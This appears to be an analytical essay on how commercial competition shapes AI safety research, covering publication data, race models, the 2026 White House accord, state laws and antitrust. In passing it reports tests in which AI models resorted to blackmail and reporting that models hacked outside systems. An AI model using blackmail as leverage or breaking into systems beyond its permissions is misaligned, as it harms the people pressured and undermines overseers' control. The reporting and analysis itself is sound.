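Even measured progress can be misleading, because some safety tests largely measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined many models' results on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, then checked how closely safety test results correlated with it. Results on tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge correlated strongly with capability, while results on sycophancy tests did not. More capable models did worse on a test that marks models down for knowledge useful for making weapons.

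If the correlation between a safety score and capability were 0.9, capability would account for 81% of the variation in the safety score. Developers competing to build more capable models would then raise their safety scores without doing any safety research. A rise in such scores is therefore poor evidence that competition encourages safety research.

Safety scores can also improve without a gain in capability. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude, working on its own, trained models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of alignment failure. It found fixes for all ten that did not make the models less capable, so a loss of capability does not explain the better scores. The training may still have improved the test results and little else, as Kutasov and colleagues found in their work. Anthropic acknowledges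 that measuring the success of alignment research is much harder than measuring known failures. If AI systems can fix measurable failures cheaply, every developer will soon be able to do so, and it will be harder for any of them to stand out that way.

### What companies publish

A company's publications give a rough idea of what research it favors. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to one topic and separately judged how research on each topic might affect a company's reputation, help it meet regulations or make its products more useful. The table shows the number of papers on each topic and how Delaney and colleagues judged its effect on usefulness.

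| Topic | Papers | Likely use in products |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | More helpful models |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect, through better understanding |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Use in higher-stakes work |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Some lessons for improving models |
| Honesty | 3 | More dependable answers |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Could make models less useful |
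| Safer alternatives to current methods | 2 | None soon |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little |
| Model organisms | 1 | Little |
| Safe interaction between AI systems | 0 | Agents that cooperate well |
| Controlling possibly misaligned AI | 0 | Little |

The six topics with some likely use in products have 72 papers, an average of 12 each. The other five have eight papers in total, an average of fewer than two each. This supports the idea that commercial value attracts research, but some topics don't fit the pattern. Honesty would be very valuable to customers but has only three papers. Interpretability has 19 papers, most of them from Anthropic, even though its benefits are indirect. Some topics were also too new to have many papers.

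*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered more organizations and a longer period. It examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. An AI model classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Each organization got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the paper's authors. By this count, 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'.

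The study also searched for words linked to particular risks. The last column of the table gives the companies' share of the papers on each subject, calculated from the study's counts.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 46% |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 32% |
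| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 27% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 24% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 20% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 13% |

Companies published unusually often on errors, which annoy paying customers, and seldom on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. This would make sense if companies choose research based on what customers will pay for. But they also published little on medicine and finance, where many customers would pay for reliability. These counts are small and come from keyword searches, which are crude.

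Strauss and colleagues conclude that commercial incentives draw companies toward alignment and testing before release, and away from studying harm from products in use. They also blame a philosophy that focuses on catastrophic risks, so their evidence doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

Researchers with no product to sell seem to neglect some of the same safety topics as companies, perhaps because the work is difficult or unfashionable. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used an AI model to sort 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. It classed 2,328 as AI safety, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Interpretability had 657 papers and alignment training had 457, while control had nine and model organisms had five. Only about a tenth of the safety papers had an author from Google DeepMind,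 OpenAI or Anthropic. Some work on the neglected topics may appear outside conferences, for example on blogs.

Publication counts don't measure how much effort companies devote to safety. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) used titles to classify 59 research posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Readers objected that the study had missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that companies keep secret most of their research on improving language models.

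The second objection applies to any share of published work, because a company may publish more of its safety research than of its capability research. A company with 100 capability projects and 25 safety projects devotes a fifth of its projects to safety. If it publishes 10 of the capability projects and 20 of the safety projects, safety makes up two-thirds of its publications. If it then publishes less of its capability work, that share rises further with no new safety work. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind, and they cite reporting that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons.

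### Copying and secrecy

Companies keep research secret because an innovator profits only until rivals catch up. Economists call an innovator's ability to keep the value of its innovation appropriability, and they call the benefits that reach others spillovers. Let π be what an improvement earns each month while only one company has it, and let T be the number of months before rivals copy it. With Δ again measuring competition, the company's total gain from the improvement is

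G = ΔπT.

If π is $10 million a month, Δ is 0.5 and rivals need six months to copy the improvement, the gain is $30 million. If tougher competition raises Δ to 1, the gain doubles to $60 million, as escape competition predicts. But if rivals can also copy the improvement in two months, the gain falls to $20 million. Competition therefore encourages customer-valued safety research only if it doesn't shorten the innovator's lead too much.

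When customers won't pay for an improvement, π is zero and so is G, however long the lead lasts. Secrecy then protects no profit, so a purely selfish company could publish the research and, as with biological safeguards, might even want rivals to use it. This would explain why companies publish safety research but keep their capability work secret.

Competition doesn't explain everything that AI companies publish. *Teaching Claude Why* describes methods that reduce misbehavior and make Claude a better product, and Kutasov and colleagues hope that other companies will use them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) presents another method that substantially reduces the same kind of misbehavior, and its code was released too. Anthropic did have time to profit from the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* before publishing them, because it had used them since Opus 4.5, which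 came out more than five months earlier. Rivals may also need details that the published account leaves out.

Recruitment is another possible reason, because researchers like to publish and to work with people whose papers they admire. But capability researchers want this just as much, and companies publish little of their work. Recruitment may therefore persuade a company to publish when the commercial loss is small, but it doesn't seem to outweigh a large one.

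Anthropic has publicized tests in which its own models resorted to blackmail, whereas a company that wanted only a good reputation would publish flattering results. Publicizing the tests might still gain Anthropic a reputation for candor, and finding similar behavior in other companies' models would reduce the embarrassment. Public spirit is a simpler explanation for some of this work, particularly since all three companies in the IAPS study began with the stated aim of reducing risks from AI. The best way to test these explanations would be to measure how long companies wait before publishing a useful safety method, and whether they wait longer when rivals are close behind.

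Secrecy can also protect the public. Delaney and colleagues note that papers on resisting attacks may help attackers, so companies may do more of this research than they publish.

### Sharing the work

Third-party safety is well suited to joint research because no company gives up an advantage over its rivals by sharing it. Suppose a method for detecting deceptive models costs $60 million to develop, and that if every developer used it, each would avoid $20 million in expected losses from accidents and the restrictions that follow. No developer would pay for it alone, but six could pay $10 million each, and each would expect to save more than it spent. A much larger number of outsiders would also be safer.

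A company could refuse to pay and still use the results. The project would still go ahead if one company refused, since the other five would pay $12 million each. If only two were willing to pay, each would owe $30 million and would drop out. A formal agreement among the companies could prevent this.

Joint research is less suited to the kinds of safety that customers value. If six developers share a way to prevent hallucinations, none can use it to win customers from the others, and price competition passes the benefit on to buyers. The developers save money by not duplicating one another's work, but they lose the chance to escape competition, so they may do less research.

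*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways for companies to work together, including testing one another's models, reporting incidents, sharing methods and pooling computing power. Companies already do some of this. Six large companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that supports outside safety research and has an arrangement for sharing information. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models.

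Companies worry that closer cooperation might break American antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat price fixing and dividing up a market as automatically illegal, but judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Joint safety research would usually have a good chance under this rule, depending on the details, but a company may still avoid a useful project for fear of an investigation. Felstead suggests that this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models.

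The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can collect only their actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. Federal agencies withdrew their guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, but companies can still ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

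The act excludes agreements to restrict output, which may be the most useful form of cooperation. If several developers agreed to stop training a type of model until they could make it safe, a court might treat the agreement as a conspiracy to keep a product off the market. A company that pauses on its own, as Anthropic did in November, makes no such agreement. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to allow joint pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review. Another proposal would copy a 2015 law that lets competitors share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust rules.

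Courts have good reason to scrutinize even cooperation on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint pollution research agreement to avoid competing to develop and install cleaner technology. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could misuse a joint safety standard in the same way if they agreed not to exceed it, because none could then win customers by being safer than the others.

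## The race to superhuman AI and rules that bind every developer

Agreements among competitors matter most if rivalry reduces third-party safety, rather than merely failing to encourage it. That can happen when safety work takes researchers, computing or time that a developer could use to make its models more capable. Competition makes a lead in capability more valuable, so a developer loses more from anything that delays getting one.

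Suppose a developer could launch its next model two weeks sooner by moving 50 researchers from third-party safety to capability work, but expects to lose an extra $100 million from accidents and government restrictions if it does. If it has no close rival, the earlier launch is worth only $40 million because customers would have waited, so it doesn't move the researchers. If a rival is about to launch a similar model and the first to launch will sign up most of the large customers, the two weeks might be worth $300 million, so it moves them. This is also escape competition, but it encourages capability research at the expense of safety.

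Experienced researchers and advanced chips are scarce, so a developer can't avoid the choice just by hiring 50 more people. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That would fit this account, although companies can be hasty for reasons other than rivalry.

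### More rivals, more speed

Formal models of this conflict go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied teams that can sacrifice safety to finish sooner. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn examine how the number of competitors changes the outcome. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

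If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the winner.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose safe AGI would bring the winner $1 trillion, and a catastrophe would cost every firm's owners the equivalent of $3 trillion, whoever caused it. If a catastrophe has a 20% chance, the expected value of winning is 0.8 × $1 trillion − 0.2 × $3 trillion, or $200 billion. If more rivals push the chance up to 30%, the expected value falls to minus $200 billion. A firm with no rivals would give up at that point. But a firm that drops out of a race has no chance of the prize and still faces an expected loss of $900 billion from a catastrophe that a rival might cause. Winning is $700 billion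 better than letting a rival win, so the firm continues.

Dziuda gives the same explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. This explanation could account for why executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such companies may have a selfish reason to want regulation, because limits on every company would relieve them of the pressure to keep up.

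Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It also makes a catastrophe less likely if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more likely if the number is higher. One plausible reason is that firms expecting a valuable prize want to protect it, while firms racing only because others are racing spend the extra resources on winning. Limits on computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in a market with few developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that governments could instead limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, or fund a cautious public project that would lead private firms to slow down.

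That advice concerns a race for a single prize. A market with fewer developers would also put less pressure on each one to make its chatbots reliable or its agents secure, and both matter to customers long before anyone builds AGI.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to compare a race between AI developers with a rule that binds them all. Three developers race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, with 5% always going to safety research. A disaster at any developer destroys all three businesses.

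If each developer puts half its computing into capability research, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Slowing down helps because it leaves more time for safety research before models become most dangerous.

Gan measures danger by a total, H, that builds up over the period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Let V be the amount by which H falls if every developer takes one more month. With N developers, a delay by just one of them achieves only V/N. That developer accepts the delay if

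V/N ≥ r + κπ(N − 1)/N.

The right-hand side is what the month costs the developer, as a fraction of its expected payoff. The monthly discount rate, r, reflects the cost of waiting for money. The other term is the lost chance of winning. In that term, π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds.

Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25%, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A developer that delays by a month loses 0.25% from waiting and 2.5% from worse odds. Its own delay removes only a third of V, so it won't delay unless V is at least 8.25%. The race therefore settles at a speed where no developer will delay alone, even though another month's delay by everyone would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

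Under a common rule, all three arrive together, so delay doesn't affect anyone's odds of winning. The developers also count the whole reduction in danger. They accept another month whenever V is at least r, which is 0.25%, a threshold one thirty-third as high. The table shows the results, including two cases that each remove only one cause of the race. Gan's formula for arrival dates gives the 37 months in the third row.

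| Situation | Computing used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each developer counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger that comes from the contest for the prize depends on whether Gan ends the contest first or first makes developers count all the danger from their own research. Ending the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate the race from the common rule, or 91%. Ending it second removes only the last 27 points, or 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger it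 creates gives every advantage of speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to that danger.

When Gan assumes that full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 69% if the contest is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, an average of 44%. In the main version, more developers make the race faster. Two developers take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four take about 15 months, with an 81% chance.

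Requiring more safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe much more if a common rule also limits speed. Gan models a requirement that every developer spend 25% of its computing on safety, five times the original share. Developers respond by putting all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. When a common rule also limits their speed, it falls to about 4%.

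In that race, developers leave no computing for customers, which no real company could sustain for long. They can do this in the model because Gan leaves customer revenue out of what they try to maximize. Including it might slow the race, since research would take chips away from paying customers, or speed it up, since better models attract more customers. Without customer revenue, the model also cannot show how rivalry affects reliability or any other safety that customers buy. And because Gan fixes the share of computing that goes to safety, rivalry in the model can reduce the time available for safety research but not the share of computing companies give it.

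The numbers are only illustrative. Gan chose κ so that racing developers would use half their computing for capability research, and this choice largely determines how important the contest looks. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ gives that result, because impatience and indifference to rivals' losses already push developers above half. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were only 5% to 10%, though the surveys did not ask them to assume a race at full speed.

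Gan also finds that developers would slow to the 69-month pace if each immediately published everything it learned about improving capability, because none could get ahead by hurrying. Fast copying discourages research that customers would pay for, and in this case that makes people safer. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also helps foreign competitors.

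### Stopping only if rivals stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and try to explain why such an agreement is hard to get.

Their model has two firms, each of which improves its technology until it decides to stop for good. The danger comes from pushing the most advanced technology further, so the danger ends only when both firms have stopped. After stopping, a firm still earns money from what it has built, but it earns less if its rival continues.

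Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival paused. If the month carries a 1% risk of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 5%, the firm would rather stop if its rival stops too. But if the rival continues, the firm that stopped still faces the danger and also loses business.

When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where the risk begins to outweigh the gain in profit. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. Competing firms still develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and possibly further.

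If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, each would prefer the other to stop first. Both may race until disaster strikes if the delay is long enough. If it is short enough, they always stop eventually, but on average they overshoot the safe-monitoring limit by a time comparable to the delay.

Distrust causes a separate problem, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, both firms race until there is a disaster. When trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. High trust makes endless racing between two reasonable firms unlikely. Faster detection of whether a firm has stopped can do harm at moderate levels of trust, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, it helps, because a firm that stops can quickly prove that it has.

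Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't include safety research, so firms can't use a pause to make the technology safer. Firms also can't resume after stopping. The model therefore fits a permanent limit on AI development better than a delay of a few weeks.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

The three models differ on what happens when one company slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are the most hopeful. If a firm can convincingly commit to moving carefully, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival stops too only if it can see that the first company has stopped and the technology is dangerous enough that the rival would rather stop than take the lead.

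Gan finds a limited benefit if one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule. The other two then cut their capability research from 50% of computing to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring.

In Gan's model, when one of several equal developers slows down a little, its rivals don't always do the same. They now have better odds of winning and more to gain from going faster, but they also expect to be richer, so any further gain matters less to them. They slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a developer would be worth without it, where N is the number of developers. This is always true with two developers. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times as much, and with four, more than eight times. Restraint is more likely to spread when a developer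 has few rivals.

Anthropic has argued that a careful developer that pauses alone could make the world less safe. This argument requires the developer that pauses to be safer than those that move ahead. Gan's results neither confirm nor refute it, because all three developers in the model are equally careful at any given speed. How much safer the pausing developer would have to be depends on how its rivals react, and Anthropic's six-week delay in November may provide some evidence of their reaction.

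### The July statement and the September accord

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to back international work on the tools and institutions that a deliberate slowdown of AI development would require. The signers included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

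The signers did not ask any company to slow down at the time. They said no developer could do so alone because of "intense competitive pressure", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports. That is roughly the situation in all three models. The tools the signers want would also address slow detection, since a developer is more likely to stop if it can quickly verify that others have. But a company that expects nobody to act on the statement can easily sign it and continue to race.

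An international effort matters because American limits would not bind Chinese developers. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear giving them the lead, and that a slowdown would threaten enormous investments. According to the same article, about 40% of the stock market's value depends on expectations about AI.

On September 12, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

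Each company is supposed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. It should also prevent its models from breaking into computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees both. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

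The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. Each company can still decide how fast to develop AI, and none has to publish its audit results.

Gan applies the race model to the accord and concludes that it would not slow developers down, because each would gain as much from speed as before. Audits might still reduce danger if they led companies to do more or better safety research. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned", but customers can't reward a developer for audit results they never see.

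The meetings could build some of the trust that Fudenberg and Koh consider necessary. They would build more if the companies also agreed on how to show one another that they had slowed down.

### State laws and the size of their fines

Three American states have gone further than the accord by imposing legal duties. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes all three laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) details the audits.

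| State and law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and respect protections for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

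New York's law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53 also allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own published framework. This gives developers some financial reason to follow the safeguards in their frameworks even if no customer wants them, much as fuel prices reward cleaner cars even when drivers don't care about pollution. But because developers can be penalized for breaking commitments they have published, they also have a reason to promise less.

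These fines are tiny relative to revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million about every eight minutes. If skipping a safeguard saves a developer $50 million, a fine has to exceed $50 million to deter it, even if regulators catch every violation. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed $500 million. A maximum fine of 1% of annual revenue would be enough for Anthropic, at about $670 million.

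The duty to disclose could matter more than the fines. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in sales, while hiding it would cost $400 million if the truth came out. With a 10% chance of exposure and a $1 million fine, hiding it has an expected cost of $40.1 million, so the developer hides it. If whistleblower protection raises the chance of exposure to 15%, the expected cost rises to about $60.2 million, only $150,000 of it from the fine, and the developer reports the incident.

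Investors could also value a developer less after an alarming audit. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If an audit took 0.1% off a $2 trillion valuation, shareholders would lose $2 billion, which is 2,000 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation.

These incentives depend on someone reacting to the information. For third-party safety, those people are mostly employees, investors and governments, not customers. Larger fines would not depend on their reactions, and competition might then strengthen developers' response to the fines, as it strengthened the response of factories facing stricter rules under the Clean Air Act.

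### Protecting established companies

Common rules can also protect the companies that ask for them. In September, Amodei proposed an exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate a slower pace. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, responded that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. In his view, such companies are asking for barriers that would protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

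Critics of the industry were also skeptical. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial rivalry makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic proposed slowing a race it was winning.

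Developers face legal risk even without a formal agreement. In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the opinions of antitrust specialists, most of whom opposed an exemption but wanted clearer official guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Another doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. Professional engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would endanger the public, and the Court rejected the argument. The Chamber is a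 business lobby and did not name the specialists, so their answers are a poor guide to opinion in the field.

One of them preferred regulation to an exemption. A government rule would bind companies without requiring them to agree with one another, which would avoid much of the antitrust problem. It could still favor established companies, because some compliance costs don't depend on company size. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but about 0.015% for Anthropic.

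A limit on speed can also preserve the leader's position. If every developer slows down equally, a company that is three months behind stays behind, and the leader worries less about being overtaken. In Gan's model, the rule is acceptable because it doesn't change anyone's odds of winning. A smaller company hoping to catch up may oppose the rule for that reason, or break it secretly.

New York's revenue threshold spares newcomers the cost of compliance. But a company can train a dangerous model before it earns $500 million a year, particularly if it has raised a lot of money from investors. A threshold based on a model's abilities or the computing used to train it would cover such a company, though it would also make it harder for newcomers to compete.
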